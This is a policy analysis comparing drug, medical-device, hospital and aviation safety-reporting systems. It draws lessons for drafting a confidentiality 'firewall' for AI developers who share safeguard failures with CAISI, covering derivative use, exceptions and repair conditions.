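The FDA had the reports, but doctors, patients and outside researchers did not. After seeing a stapler malfunction, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had experienced the same thing or knew a colleague who had. A surgeon who looked up the stapler in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, would have seen only part of its record.

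The FDA had begun to wind the program down in mid-2017, when it revoked the exemptions for saline breast implants and some other devices. It nevertheless accepted more than 190,000 injury reports through the program in the first nine months of 2018. After the news coverage it moved faster:

- In May 2019 it announced that it would end the program and that makers would have to file individual, public reports, according to Brennan (2019), in *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting for Devices*.
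- In June it released the old reports, more than 6 million of them. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* puts the number of incidents that became public for the first time at 5.7 million.
- A newer program still lets makers summarize malfunctions, but the FDA publishes the summaries and does not accept deaths or serious injuries through it.

Breast implants show how much summaries could conceal. Their makers had used the program for more than 350,000 apparent injuries, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. (ICIJ is the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.)

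The program kept reports secret but had no firewall. The FDA could have acted on any of them, so the program provides no evidence of how companies respond when a regulator promises not to. It is also weak evidence on whether secrecy makes companies more candid, because the makers had to report either way and the summaries saved them work. A researcher could learn more from the exemptions that the FDA revoked in 2017. If reports of injuries from saline implants fell once they had to be public, while reports on devices that kept their exemptions did not, publicity was probably making companies less forthcoming.

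The FDA was the only reader of the program's reports, so risks it regarded as well known were not well known to the surgeons using the staplers. A CAISI firewall combined with strict confidentiality could leave AI's users similarly uninformed, even if developers told CAISI everything.

### Hospitals got a privilege

In 2000 the Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human*, a report on deaths from medical mistakes. It recommended a national system for reporting mistakes and learning from them. A similar system had already worked in aviation. Hospitals feared that their reports would end up in court. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets hospitals report to patient safety organizations (PSOs), mostly private bodies that analyze mistakes and advise their members.

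Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug. The medical chart records the dose, and the Act does not protect the chart. The hospital then prepares an analysis for its PSO, explaining that two vials looked alike and the ward was short-staffed. Once the hospital sends the analysis, it is privileged. With limited exceptions, a court cannot order the hospital to hand it over, a licensing board cannot use it to discipline the nurse, and nobody can get it under FOIA. The patient can still use the chart to sue.

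This protection is stronger than either CAISI clause in three ways. It blocks private plaintiffs as well as governments. It covers the hospital's own copy, so a regulator cannot get around it by demanding the document from the hospital. And the Act bars regulators, accreditors and health insurers from serving as the recipient (a PSO), whereas CAISI belongs to a department that has ordered AI models off the market.

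The Act also created a national database. A contractor removes identifying details before any federal agency sees the data. The agency in charge, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, has no access to the identifiable reports, and neither does the rest of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

### Hospitals joined, and most were glad they had

The inspector general of HHS (HHS OIG) surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals in 2018, and 79% replied. According to HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), 59% of hospitals worked with a patient safety organization (PSO). Of those, 97% found the relationship valuable, 80% said the PSO's feedback had helped prevent harm, and 63% believed it had brought measurable improvement.

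These are the opinions of hospitals that chose to join, and the inspectors did not check them against patients' records. The reasons they gave are more informative. The legal privilege was very important to 83% of members, compared with 87% for learning from the PSO's analysis and 94% for improving safety.

Almost all the hospitals that stayed out of the program (97%) said it duplicated other safety work, and 87% mentioned the workload. Nearly three-quarters said doubts about the protection of their data were a factor. Many of these hospitals would probably have stayed out even if the law had been perfectly clear.

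One PSO told the inspectors that its membership quadrupled after it began holding "safe tables", confidential meetings where staff from different hospitals discuss what went wrong. It said hospitals that were hesitant to submit written reports would still talk there. This is only one organization's account, but it is direct evidence that some people are franker when a conversation is protected. It also suggests that counting documents could miss much of the candor that a firewall produces. For example, an engineer might explain the broken filter to CAISI in a meeting long before the company's lawyer approved an email about it.

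### Could a hospital hide a required record?

Hospitals must also keep records and file reports under state and federal law. If a hospital stores such a record in the system that it uses for its PSO, it can argue that the record has become privileged. The courts have disagreed about this, as HHS OIG recounts:

- In 2012 an Illinois appeals court held that a pharmacy's incident reports were protected. The state's licensing regulator had demanded them from Walgreens while investigating pharmacists, so here the privilege did keep evidence from a regulator.
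- In 2014 Kentucky's supreme court held that reports created to comply with state law were not protected.
- In 2016 the same court held that documents made solely for a PSO were privileged. It added that a hospital may keep other information in the same system, but that doing so does not excuse it from reporting to the government.
- In 2017 Florida's supreme court reached a conclusion similar to Kentucky's first one.

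The US Supreme Court declined to review the 2014 and 2017 decisions. In 2016, HHS tried to settle the matter with guidance that information prepared for any purpose other than reporting to a PSO is not protected. But in the 2018 survey, 57% of the hospitals that worked with a PSO still found it challenging to work out what the privilege covered.

Unclear limits on what is protected can keep evidence from regulators, as the Illinois decision illustrates, and can also make hospitals less candid. After the Florida litigation, according to one PSO, some hospitals there stopped sharing safety information because they no longer knew what was safe to send.

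The June draft of the AI bill could lead to the same dispute when a developer emails CAISI about a safeguard failure that it also has to report. In Kentucky, the answer depends on why the hospital created the document, which works reasonably well for a report with one purpose. But a developer's test log has several purposes. Engineers use it to repair the safeguard, managers use it to decide whether to launch, and the company may then send it to CAISI.

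### Few hospital reports reached the national database

Seven years after the favorable survey, HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the program had helped some hospitals but had "fallen short" nationally. In 2022, only 3 of the 44 PSOs that reported working with hospitals sent anything to the national database. The database received about 200,000 reports that year, although one PSO alone said it collected 500,000 a year.

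Some hospitals feared that HHS would punish them for the mistakes they shared, even though the law was almost 20 years old and no HHS agency could see which hospital had sent a report. Their suspicion had some basis, because state inspectors working for Medicare had occasionally asked hospitals for privileged material. If hospitals doubt protections this strong, AI developers will have reason to doubt much weaker ones at CAISI.

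Fear was only one of the obstacles. To contribute, PSOs had to convert their reports into a standard format, which about half of those working with hospitals did not use. In return they got mostly broad trends that helped them little, so they had no strong business reason to contribute, whatever protection the law offered. The inspectors relied on agency survey data and interviews with a small number of PSOs, hospitals and experts, so they could describe these obstacles but not measure how much each one mattered.

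Experts at a patient safety group also alleged that hospitals were misusing the privilege by reporting events to a PSO to keep information about them from patients and their families. HHS OIG did not establish whether this was true. The privilege makes such misuse hard to detect because outsiders cannot read the reports to see why hospitals sent them.

Patients did not become much safer overall. The inspector general estimated that hospitals harmed 27% of their Medicare patients in 2008, around the time the program started, and 25% in 2018. Hospitals did get better at noticing harm, missing 86% of harmful events in the earlier study and 49% in the later one. Electronic records and many other safety programs arrived in the same decade, so neither trend is strong evidence about the privilege's effect.

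### Hospitals also ignored the reports they had to file

Like protected reporting, compulsory reporting disappointed. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), inspectors followed up 94 harmful events that hospitals had recorded in their own systems. Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to the government, but the hospitals reported only five.

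Hospitals complied least with state rules, reporting only one of the eight events those rules covered. Two of the unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths. Some staff had wrongly concluded that an infection did not meet the reporting criteria, and others could not say whether anyone had filed a report. This looks more like confusion than concealment, although a hospital with something to hide might give the same answers.

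The hospitals reported one in three of the 15 events that they had to report, compared with 7 of the 79 (about one in eleven) that they did not, which suggests that the duty had some effect. But 15 events are too few for a firm conclusion, and they involved the kinds of harm that hospitals would be most likely to take seriously anyway.

The count of seven leaves out anything hospitals sent to PSOs, because the Act protects that information. The inspectors could not compare protected reports with unprotected ones from the same hospitals, which would have been the best available test of whether the privilege worked.

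### How far the comparison goes

| | Drug reactions | Device summaries until 2019 | Hospital reports to PSOs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the law require reports? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could regulators use them? | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| Could the public see them? | Yes, without names | No | No |
| What happened | Most reports that companies filed were on time, but deaths were slower | The FDA received millions of reports that doctors could not see | Most hospitals joined, but few reports reached the national database |

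Drug companies appear to have reported more to a regulator than hospitals did with a firewall, but the two can't be fairly compared because they have different things to report and different things to lose. A drug company mostly passes on other people's accounts of harm that the drug may not have caused, and staying silent is risky because the doctor can go to the FDA directly. A hospital is explaining its own staff's mistake, often to an outsider who would never otherwise have heard of it, and an identifiable patient may have a lawyer who wants that explanation.

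Drug makers have kept reporting for four decades even though regulators can use what they send, because the law requires the reports and others can report the same events. This weakens the simple claim that AI companies will stop reporting if a regulator can use their reports. Hospitals got stronger legal protection than any AI bill offers, but many still held back because reporting was laborious, the benefits were small or they did not trust the promise of protection. Their experience suggests that legal protection alone is not enough to make organizations share.

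The drug system is the better guide to AI incidents that outsiders can see, such as a public model helping a user with an intrusion. Someone else could report the incident, and the company can pass on the facts without judging the cause. Hospitals are the better guide to frank discussion of why a safeguard failed, which a company can easily avoid writing down. For that kind of discussion, the evidence gives a firewall some support, mainly from hospitals' stated reasons for joining and the popularity of safe tables.

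The broken filter falls between the two, since it is a test result that only the company has seen. The nearest medical equivalent is the aprotinin database, and that case is not very reassuring about either system. The FDA's power to punish did not get the database disclosed in time. A privilege might have, but the FDA would then have known that the drug could be dangerous without being able to use the evidence to warn anyone.

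## Checking the record: aviation safety reports

People who work in American aviation have sent NASA more than 2.3 million confidential safety reports since 1976, according to the agency's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Railroads, hospitals and fire services have copied the system, and supporters of protected reporting cite it more than any other. But nearly all the reports NASA receives come from individuals, while an AI firewall would protect companies. The aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), deals with companies through other programs, and those programs have a worse record.

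| Program | Who reports to whom | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report to NASA | The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone, with two exceptions |
| Airline employee programs | Employees report to a committee of their airline, their union and the FAA | No discipline based on an accepted report |
| Voluntary disclosure | Airlines report their own violations to the FAA | No fine if the airline fixes the cause |
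| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) | Airlines and others send data to MITRE, an outside contractor | MITRE removes names, and outsiders see little |

### Pilots would not report to the FAA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. United had also told the FAA, which "didn't know what to do with the information", a former director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) told the pilots' association AOPA.

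The FAA started its own reporting program in May 1975. According to the agency chronology reprinted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), the FAA promised not to discipline pilots and controllers who reported promptly, except for crimes, accidents, recklessness, gross negligence and willful misconduct. The former director said the program had received no reports after six months. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes about a year "without result". Pilots had earlier helped the FAA with a study of near collisions and believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. Their main union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

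NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of safety reports on April 15, 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. It sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards, and 70 of them led to action.

Both programs promised much the same immunity, so this is unusually direct evidence that the recipient matters. Pilots' groups may explain part of the difference, because they had opposed the first program but agreed to recommend the second. Still, the FAA's promise not to punish people evidently did little to encourage reporting while the FAA itself was reading the reports. CAISI falls somewhere between the two agencies because, like NASA, it can't punish anyone, but it belongs to a department that has forced an AI company to withdraw its models.

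### How NASA handles a report

Suppose a pilot descends below her assigned altitude by mistake and nobody is hurt. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens if she reports it:

1. She sends NASA a form with her name on a detachable strip.
2. NASA checks whether she has described a crime or an accident. If so, it passes the report on with her name attached. Crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them.
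3. Otherwise, NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her as a receipt. It keeps no copy of the strip and removes identifying details from the report.
4. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others without naming her.
5. The FAA may still learn of the descent from another source, such as radar, and find that she broke the rules. If she can prove that she reported within ten days, it will not fine her or suspend her license.

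The last step applies only if the violation was inadvertent and does not show that she is unfit to fly, and if the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.

ASRS combines a firewall with a safe harbor. The firewall is a regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, that bars the FAA from using a report "or information derived therefrom" in an enforcement action, except for crimes and accidents. That wording covers derivative use, which the CAISI clauses don't mention. If a pilot broke a rule deliberately, the firewall still applies but the safe harbor doesn't, so the FAA can still punish her based on other evidence.

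The regulation restricts only enforcement, so the FAA can still write rules based on what pilots report. NASA says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. A developer could use the CAISI clauses to contest a similar rule.

Under the original immunity, one report within five days protected everyone involved in the incident, including people who had not reported it. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to end this "blanket immunity" because he thought it prevented proper enforcement. Pilots' groups protested and he compromised. Under today's rules, only a person who reports can claim the waiver. ASRS was nonetheless receiving about 32,000 reports a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), so it did not need blanket immunity to grow.

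### Report counts say little about accidents

NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, of which 4,695 came from airline and air-taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics. About 42% of reports involve no violation, according to AOPA. The people who file those don't need immunity for themselves, so many must have other reasons to report, such as wanting the hazard fixed.

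NASA calls the number of accidents prevented by aviation safety reporting "unknowable", and it warned in an earlier paper, *ASRS*, that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. A New York Times investigation quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* found that the number of near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade, but the newspaper could not tell whether flying had become more dangerous or people were reporting more.

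A falling count is just as ambiguous. When employees of charter airlines filed fewer reports in 2025, a safety foundation that collects them said that operations might have become safer or employees might have stopped taking part. AIN (2025) considered the second explanation more likely, because ASRS was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month.

After President Reagan fired most of the country's air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA pointed to a decline in reported near collisions as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group used FOIA to obtain the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that had never reached the database. According to *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), the FAA corrected its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, which turned the decline into an increase.

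Even the corrected figures were a poor guide to accidents. Pilots reported 758 near collisions in 1985, but there were 24 midair collisions that year, the second-lowest total in two decades. The consumer group caught the FAA's error only because it could obtain the original reports. A strict FOIA exemption would prevent outsiders from checking CAISI's figures in the same way.

### Pilots and airlines have different reasons to report

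A pilot who loses her license can't work. ASRS offers to protect her from that if she fills in a form. An airline that breaks a rule mainly fears a fine, which it can weigh against the cost of grounding aircraft.

Pilots and airlines also differ in how likely they are to get caught. Controllers or other crews may have seen a pilot's mistake, or radar may have recorded it, so her report is a kind of insurance. An airline's missed inspection may appear only in its own maintenance records. The pilot also benefits personally if someone fixes a hazard, because she may fly through it again next week.

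The success of ASRS is therefore better evidence about employees than about companies. The closest equivalent in AI would be an engineer who reports the broken filter on her own. The CAISI clauses wouldn't help her, because they don't protect employees from their employers.

The airline employee programs come closer to the situation inside an AI company. An employee reports to a committee of representatives from the airline's management, the union and the FAA. The committee rejects reports that suggest gross negligence, a deliberate violation, a crime, drug or alcohol use, or falsification. If it accepts a report, nobody can use the report to discipline the employee, and the public can't see it. The committee can then press for corrective action.

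The FAA reads these reports, which appears to contradict the lesson of 1975, but the union also sits on the committee and can object if the FAA breaks its promise. AI developers' employees generally have no union to do the same.

NASA's *ASRS* paper warns that in such programs an airline may suppress findings that embarrass it or help its competitors. The rest of the industry then doesn't learn about the hazard, as happened before the TWA crash. In a 2009 audit, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program*, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that inadequate FAA guidance had allowed inconsistent use and potential abuse of the employee programs. The FAA also had no way to compile the reports fully and look for national trends.

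### Southwest reported a violation and kept flying

Voluntary disclosure by airlines is a safe harbor, not a firewall. The FAA waives the fine if an airline reports that it broke a rule, stops the violation and presents a plan to fix the underlying cause. In 2007, Southwest Airlines got the waiver without stopping the violation.

In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for cracks. On March 14, 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft, and it told its FAA inspector the next day. In *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), Scovel, then the Transportation Department's inspector general, recounts what followed.

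FAA rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft. The inspector did not insist on this, and encouraged Southwest to file a formal disclosure to avoid a penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure on March 19, and Southwest said it was now in compliance. But the aircraft were still flying, and they made 1,451 flights in the eight days after Southwest first told the FAA, carrying about 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five of them.

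Scovel blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the airline and the FAA office that oversaw it:

- The same inspector could accept a disclosure and close the case without a manager reviewing it.
- Southwest's manager for voluntary disclosures had worked for that inspector at the FAA until two weeks before joining the airline.
- The FAA kept accepting disclosures without making sure that Southwest had fixed the cause. The airline violated four safety directives a total of eight times between December 2006 and the spring of 2008.
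- The FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with such directives since 1999, although one of its own inspectors had been raising concerns since 2003.

That inspector was one of two whistleblowers in the case. The FAA took him off oversight duties for five months after an anonymous complaint that it never substantiated. By April 2007, an internal review had found that his colleague had let the aircraft fly, but the FAA took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. It eventually proposed a fine of more than $10 million.

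Southwest's disclosure gave the FAA information it had failed to find itself, so the program did produce candor. It failed because nobody enforced the condition attached to the waiver. An AI firewall conditional on a repair would run the same risk if the officials who check the repair also depended on the company's goodwill.

Scovel recommended that a second official review each disclosure and that inspectors verify the repair before closing a case. The FAA agreed to both but rejected a proposal to rotate supervising inspectors so that they would not grow too close to one airline.

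The problem recurred at the same office. A later FAA investigation found that the office had accepted voluntary disclosures from Southwest for several events that did not qualify, including two accidents in 2019. The office had also knowingly let the airline operate 88 aircraft whose required inspections were incomplete.

### The FAA had the data before the 2025 collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The jet was approaching runway 33, and the helicopter was on a charted route that passed beneath the jet's path. Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport for years. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists which reports existed and who could see them.

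| Source | Close calls near the airport | Who had access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline pilots' reports to employee programs | 85, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA air traffic managers and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic managers and ASIAS |
| Reports to NASA | 33, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
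| FAA flight-tracking data | 348 encounters within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic managers |
| Army near-miss reports | None | The Army |

The airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year, while radar recorded about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet. Some of those encounters were probably legal, because pilots near the airport could take responsibility for keeping clear of aircraft they could see. But the comparison shows that a regulator that relies on voluntary reports may miss many close encounters.

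Some of the reports described events very similar to the accident. In April 2024 an airline pilot told NASA that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below his aircraft as he approached to land, and that controllers had given no warning. His report, which was in the public database, suggested better separation between landing aircraft and helicopters flying along the river.

Limits on use don't explain why the FAA failed to act. Its air traffic managers had at least some access to almost every source in the table, and the rules on voluntary reports only restrict punishment. The FAA could have moved the helicopter route without punishing anyone, and it didn't need permission to use its own radar.

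Inattention and resistance within the agency explain much more. An automated FAA system flagged 874 risky encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but the staff who reviewed them classed none as a near midair collision. After a near miss in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, but senior managers did not adopt the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on pilots' charts. The FAA refused because it used that word only for hazards on the ground. At the NTSB's hearing, FAA officials acknowledged that they had missed the signs.

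Limits on access did keep information from others who could have helped. PSA Airlines saw pilots' reports and some collision warnings through ASIAS, but not the FAA's tracking data. Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The Army would have had trouble seeing the danger from its own records, but it also had not joined ASIAS, had not asked the FAA for data and did not routinely use public data.

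The NTSB blamed both limited access to the data and limited use of it. The FAA's inattention seems the more important cause, because the FAA had the evidence and the authority to move the route.

ASIAS, which had more than 250 participants by 2024, including 45 airlines, also restricts what accident investigators can see. Under a 2012 agreement, its board must approve each NTSB request for data and review anything the NTSB wants to publish from the data. After PSA Airlines Flight 5342 collided with an Army helicopter, investigators received only summaries of the voluntary reports. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that ASIAS's early counts of close encounters also conflicted with later ones. The FAA had no standard definition of such an encounter.

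Fear of reporting also remained. Controllers told the NTSB that they felt comfortable using their voluntary program, but a former quality specialist at the airport's tower said that violations of separation rules largely went unreported because managers thought reports made the tower "look bad". She also said she had faced retaliation for raising safety problems. A promise not to discipline people for their reports doesn't protect them from managers who don't want those reports.

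As a remedy, the NTSB mostly proposed better measurement. It asked the FAA to define what counts as a close encounter, publish a database of these encounters and promptly tell everyone involved in one.

### How an AI firewall would differ

The firewall in the June draft of the Great American AI Act resembles ASRS in its basic design, though many details differ. In both, sharing is voluntary, the recipient can't punish anyone, and the law limits what regulators may do with the information.

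| | ASRS | Airlines' voluntary disclosure | CAISI clause in the June draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets protection | The individual | The airline | The organization that supplies the information |
| Who receives the report | NASA | The regulator | CAISI, part of the Commerce Department |
| Does the regulator learn who reported? | No, except for crimes and accidents | Yes | Possibly, because CAISI may pass the information on |
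| Are crimes and accidents excluded? | Yes | Accidents are | No |
| Must the reporter fix the problem? | No | Yes | No |
| Derivative use | Barred in enforcement | Allowed | Not addressed |

Anonymity would be the hardest feature to copy, because NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but CAISI deals with only a few developers. An AI firewall would therefore have to rely much more on the legal promise, which failed to persuade pilots in 1975.

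The FAA also has ways of finding problems that AI regulators lack. It can track aircraft on radar, inspect airlines and require reports of serious events. A pilot who doesn't report her mistake risks losing the waiver if the FAA discovers it. The studies of environmental self-audits also suggest that the risk of discovery encourages disclosure, but the company with the broken filter faces much less of that risk.

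Under the airlines' voluntary disclosure program, that company would have to repair the filter on the model already in public use to avoid a fine. Southwest's passengers were at risk because an inspector ignored the duty to fix the problem. The June draft does not require companies to fix the problems they disclose.

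## Drafting a firewall that does not hide violations

Congress has twice had to narrow a law because people used it to escape punishment by volunteering information. In 1857, after a newspaper reporter refused to tell a House committee who had told him about corrupt congressmen, Congress promised committee witnesses immunity for anything they testified about. People who had committed crimes soon arranged to testify. One senator said they included a man who had stolen $2 million in bonds from the Interior Department. In 1862 Congress replaced this immunity with a rule that only barred using witnesses' testimony against them, as *Proposed Federal Immunity Legislation*, an article in the Washington University Law Quarterly, recounts.

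The problem returned in 1906 in an antitrust case against Armour & Co. A federal court in Illinois held that prosecutors had to drop the charges against some defendants because those defendants had given information to the Department of Commerce and Labor, the predecessor of the department that now houses CAISI. They had given it to a department official without a subpoena or oath. President Theodore Roosevelt complained that the ruling came "measurably near making the law a farce", and Congress changed the law within four months, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Welden* (1964).

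Those laws gave immunity for the whole affair, which a firewall does not. But a loosely worded firewall could come close.

### How a company could misuse a firewall

Suppose the company whose filter fails in 12 of 30 tries has known about the failures for two months while still promising customers that the filter works. On Monday it hears that a former employee has complained to the state attorney general. On Tuesday it sends CAISI the test log, the engineers' emails and a sales memo that repeats the promise. It does not repair the filter. Three weeks later, the attorney general subpoenas the same records.

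Her case now depends on the wording of the firewall. A broad firewall might forbid governments from using any information shared with CAISI, or anything derived from it, against the company. A narrow one might forbid only the use of the company's message to CAISI as evidence.

| Evidence | Under the broad bar | Under the narrow bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The message to CAISI | Barred | Barred |
| The test log, emails and memo on the company's servers | The company can argue that they are barred | Usable |
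| The former employee's complaint | The company can argue that it repeats protected information | Usable |
| The attorney general's own tests of the public model | The company can argue that she got the idea from CAISI | Usable |

The company might lose all three arguments under the broad bar, but resolving them could take years. Santa Clara County's weak claim of federal protection helped it withhold a map for three years.

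Under the narrow bar, the company gains almost nothing from its sudden openness, but an honest company doesn't gain much either. If an honest company wrote to CAISI the morning after finding the flaw and CAISI passed the message on, the attorney general would know exactly which records to subpoena.

A good clause should therefore leave a regulator about where she would have been if the company had said nothing. The broad bar leaves her worse off, because she would have had the complaint and the test log anyway. Under the narrow bar she is better off, because the honest company's message gives her a lead she would not otherwise have had. A drafter looking for a better clause has eight choices to make.

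### Protect the message or the facts?

Developers would prefer a clause that protects the facts, because a company can face a penalty for a failed filter no matter how the regulator proves the failure. Protecting the facts might bring in more reports, but it lets a company choose which evidence to remove from a future case. The clause should therefore protect only the message.

Some documents need more protection than that. Suppose CAISI asks the engineers why they missed the flaw, and they write a frank analysis that they would not otherwise have written. If the attorney general can subpoena the company's copy, they will be less frank next time. The clause can protect both CAISI's copy and the company's copy of a document that exists only because the evaluator asked for it, and leave ordinary records such as test logs open to subpoena. Companies may respond by labeling everything "prepared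 for CAISI", so a document that also served another purpose should get no protection.

If the protection is too broad, companies will send CAISI batches of old records soon after a complaint or subpoena. If it is too narrow, they will brief CAISI by phone and avoid writing anything down.

### Direct use only, or derivative use too?

A firewall that bars only direct use of the shared data is easy for regulators to work with, because they can still investigate what the company disclosed, but it does little to reassure a nervous developer. Extending the bar to derivative use, meaning evidence found by following up the disclosure, solves the developer's problem, but then someone has to prove where the evidence came from.

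American criminal law has a well-developed answer. In 1971, prosecutors obtained an order for several witnesses to testify before a federal grand jury in California, under a law that barred the government from using their testimony against them. The witnesses still refused, arguing that only full immunity from prosecution could replace their Fifth Amendment right not to testify against themselves in a criminal case. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to two. The majority held that barring the use of the testimony and any evidence derived from it was enough, because this left both sides in "substantially the same position" as if the witness had claimed the right to stay silent.

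The burden of proof works like this:

1. The accused shows that he testified under immunity about matters related to the case.
2. The prosecution must then prove that all the evidence it wants to use came from a "legitimate source wholly independent" of the testimony. It can't just deny that the testimony helped.
3. The court excludes any evidence that fails the test.

The witnesses had objected that nobody could trace all the subtle ways testimony helps a prosecutor. The Court replied that the burden of proof solves this problem, since the accused does not have to rely on the prosecutor's good faith. But the burden can defeat a sound case. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because his immunized, televised testimony to Congress might have influenced the witnesses against him.

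AI developers don't need the full *Kastigar* protection. The Constitution required it because the government was forcing people to speak. A developer shares information voluntarily, a company has no Fifth Amendment privilege, and the attorney general's case would probably be civil. Congress could therefore require the developer to show that the attorney general's office had access to its message before she collected her evidence. If the developer showed this, she would have to prove that her evidence came from an independent source, but only on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. If CAISI kept a log of everyone who read each message, most regulators could quickly settle whether they had access.

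A bar on direct use alone is failing if investigations keep opening shortly after companies write to CAISI about the same problem. A bar on derivative use is failing if regulators drop cases that began with a customer's complaint because they are unwilling to argue over where their evidence came from.

### Penalties, rules and emergencies

A clause that bars only penalties lets agencies write better rules from what developers report, as the FAA did with its sterile cockpit rule. A new rule may hurt a developer more than a fine would, but it will normally bind competitors too, and the agency has to justify it in public. Since the agency can't publish a confidential finding, it should repeat the test or find public evidence before it acts. The bar should also cover any rule so specific that it fits only one company's product, because such a rule is really a penalty.

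The firewall needs an exception for emergencies, such as a released model that gives real help with a biological weapon. Officials could overuse this exception, so it should require the head of an agency to explain the imminent risk in writing. It should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, by which time the government would need other evidence. The exception should not allow officials to fine the company on the basis of its warning.

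Repeated renewals would be a sign that the exception is too loose. An exception that is too tight is harder to notice, because the only evidence may be a serious warning in CAISI's files that nobody acted on.

### What to leave outside the firewall

If a law already requires a report, protecting it with a firewall takes evidence away from regulators and may bring in little new information. CIRCIA reflects the opposite view, that a firewall makes even compulsory reports more complete. A drafter can get some of that benefit by leaving the required facts usable and protecting any further explanation the company volunteers.

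The findings of compulsory audits should stay outside the firewall for the same reason. Voluntary audits, like those that six companies promised the White House in September, are harder to decide. A developer may hire a less thorough auditor if regulators can use the findings, but it may report all its bad news through the auditor to shield it if they can't.

*Crimes.* The exception should cover only crimes that people at the company committed deliberately. An exception for every crime would be too wide. When an AI model breaks into another company's computers, prosecutors may suspect a computer crime even though nobody intended the break-in, and CAISI badly needs to hear about such events.

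The immunity law in *Kastigar* let prosecutors use immunized testimony to prove perjury. A firewall needs a similar exception for knowing falsehoods. Otherwise, a company that had counted 12 failures in 30 could report "rare failures" and keep its protection. The firewall should still protect honest mistakes, because a company that can lose protection over a wrong number will spend weeks checking every number before sharing anything.

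If developers often correct their earlier reports, that would suggest they trust the exception for falsehoods. Frequent arguments over whether a report was mandatory would suggest that the drafter did not clearly separate mandatory reports from voluntary ones.

### Prompt disclosure and repair

Southwest kept flying its aircraft after it disclosed the missed inspections, which is reason enough to make protection depend on a repair. But a company deciding whether to disclose a problem then can't know if its protection will last. Some failures also have no known repair, so a developer would report only the flaws it could easily fix.

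The clause can reduce this problem by accepting other steps that protect users, such as warning customers, switching off a feature or withdrawing the model. The EPA gave polluters 21 days to disclose a violation and 60 days to correct it. Software companies can usually disclose faster, though retraining a model may take longer than 60 days. The time limits should run from the moment any employee has the test result, because a company could otherwise delay its official "discovery" until its lawyers were ready.

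If CAISI certifies nearly every repair and retests almost none, the condition has become a formality.

### Keeping the evaluator apart from the regulator

A repair condition makes this separation harder, since somebody has to decide when a company has lost its protection. If CAISI decides, developers will treat it as a regulator. CAISI should report only what it can test, such as whether the filter still fails, and a court should decide the consequences.

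The New York office that administers the state's new AI law also enforces parts of it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Mandatory reports therefore go to people who understand them and can act on them. For voluntary reports, though, this arrangement resembles the FAA's failed program of 1975.

With complete separation, the evaluator could find a serious problem and nobody with the power to act would hear about it. The emergency exception helps with the worst cases. For the others, CAISI could describe a weakness to regulators without naming the company, although there are so few developers that regulators might guess which one it is. The clause should also make anyone who has read a company's messages wait a year or two before working on a case against that company.

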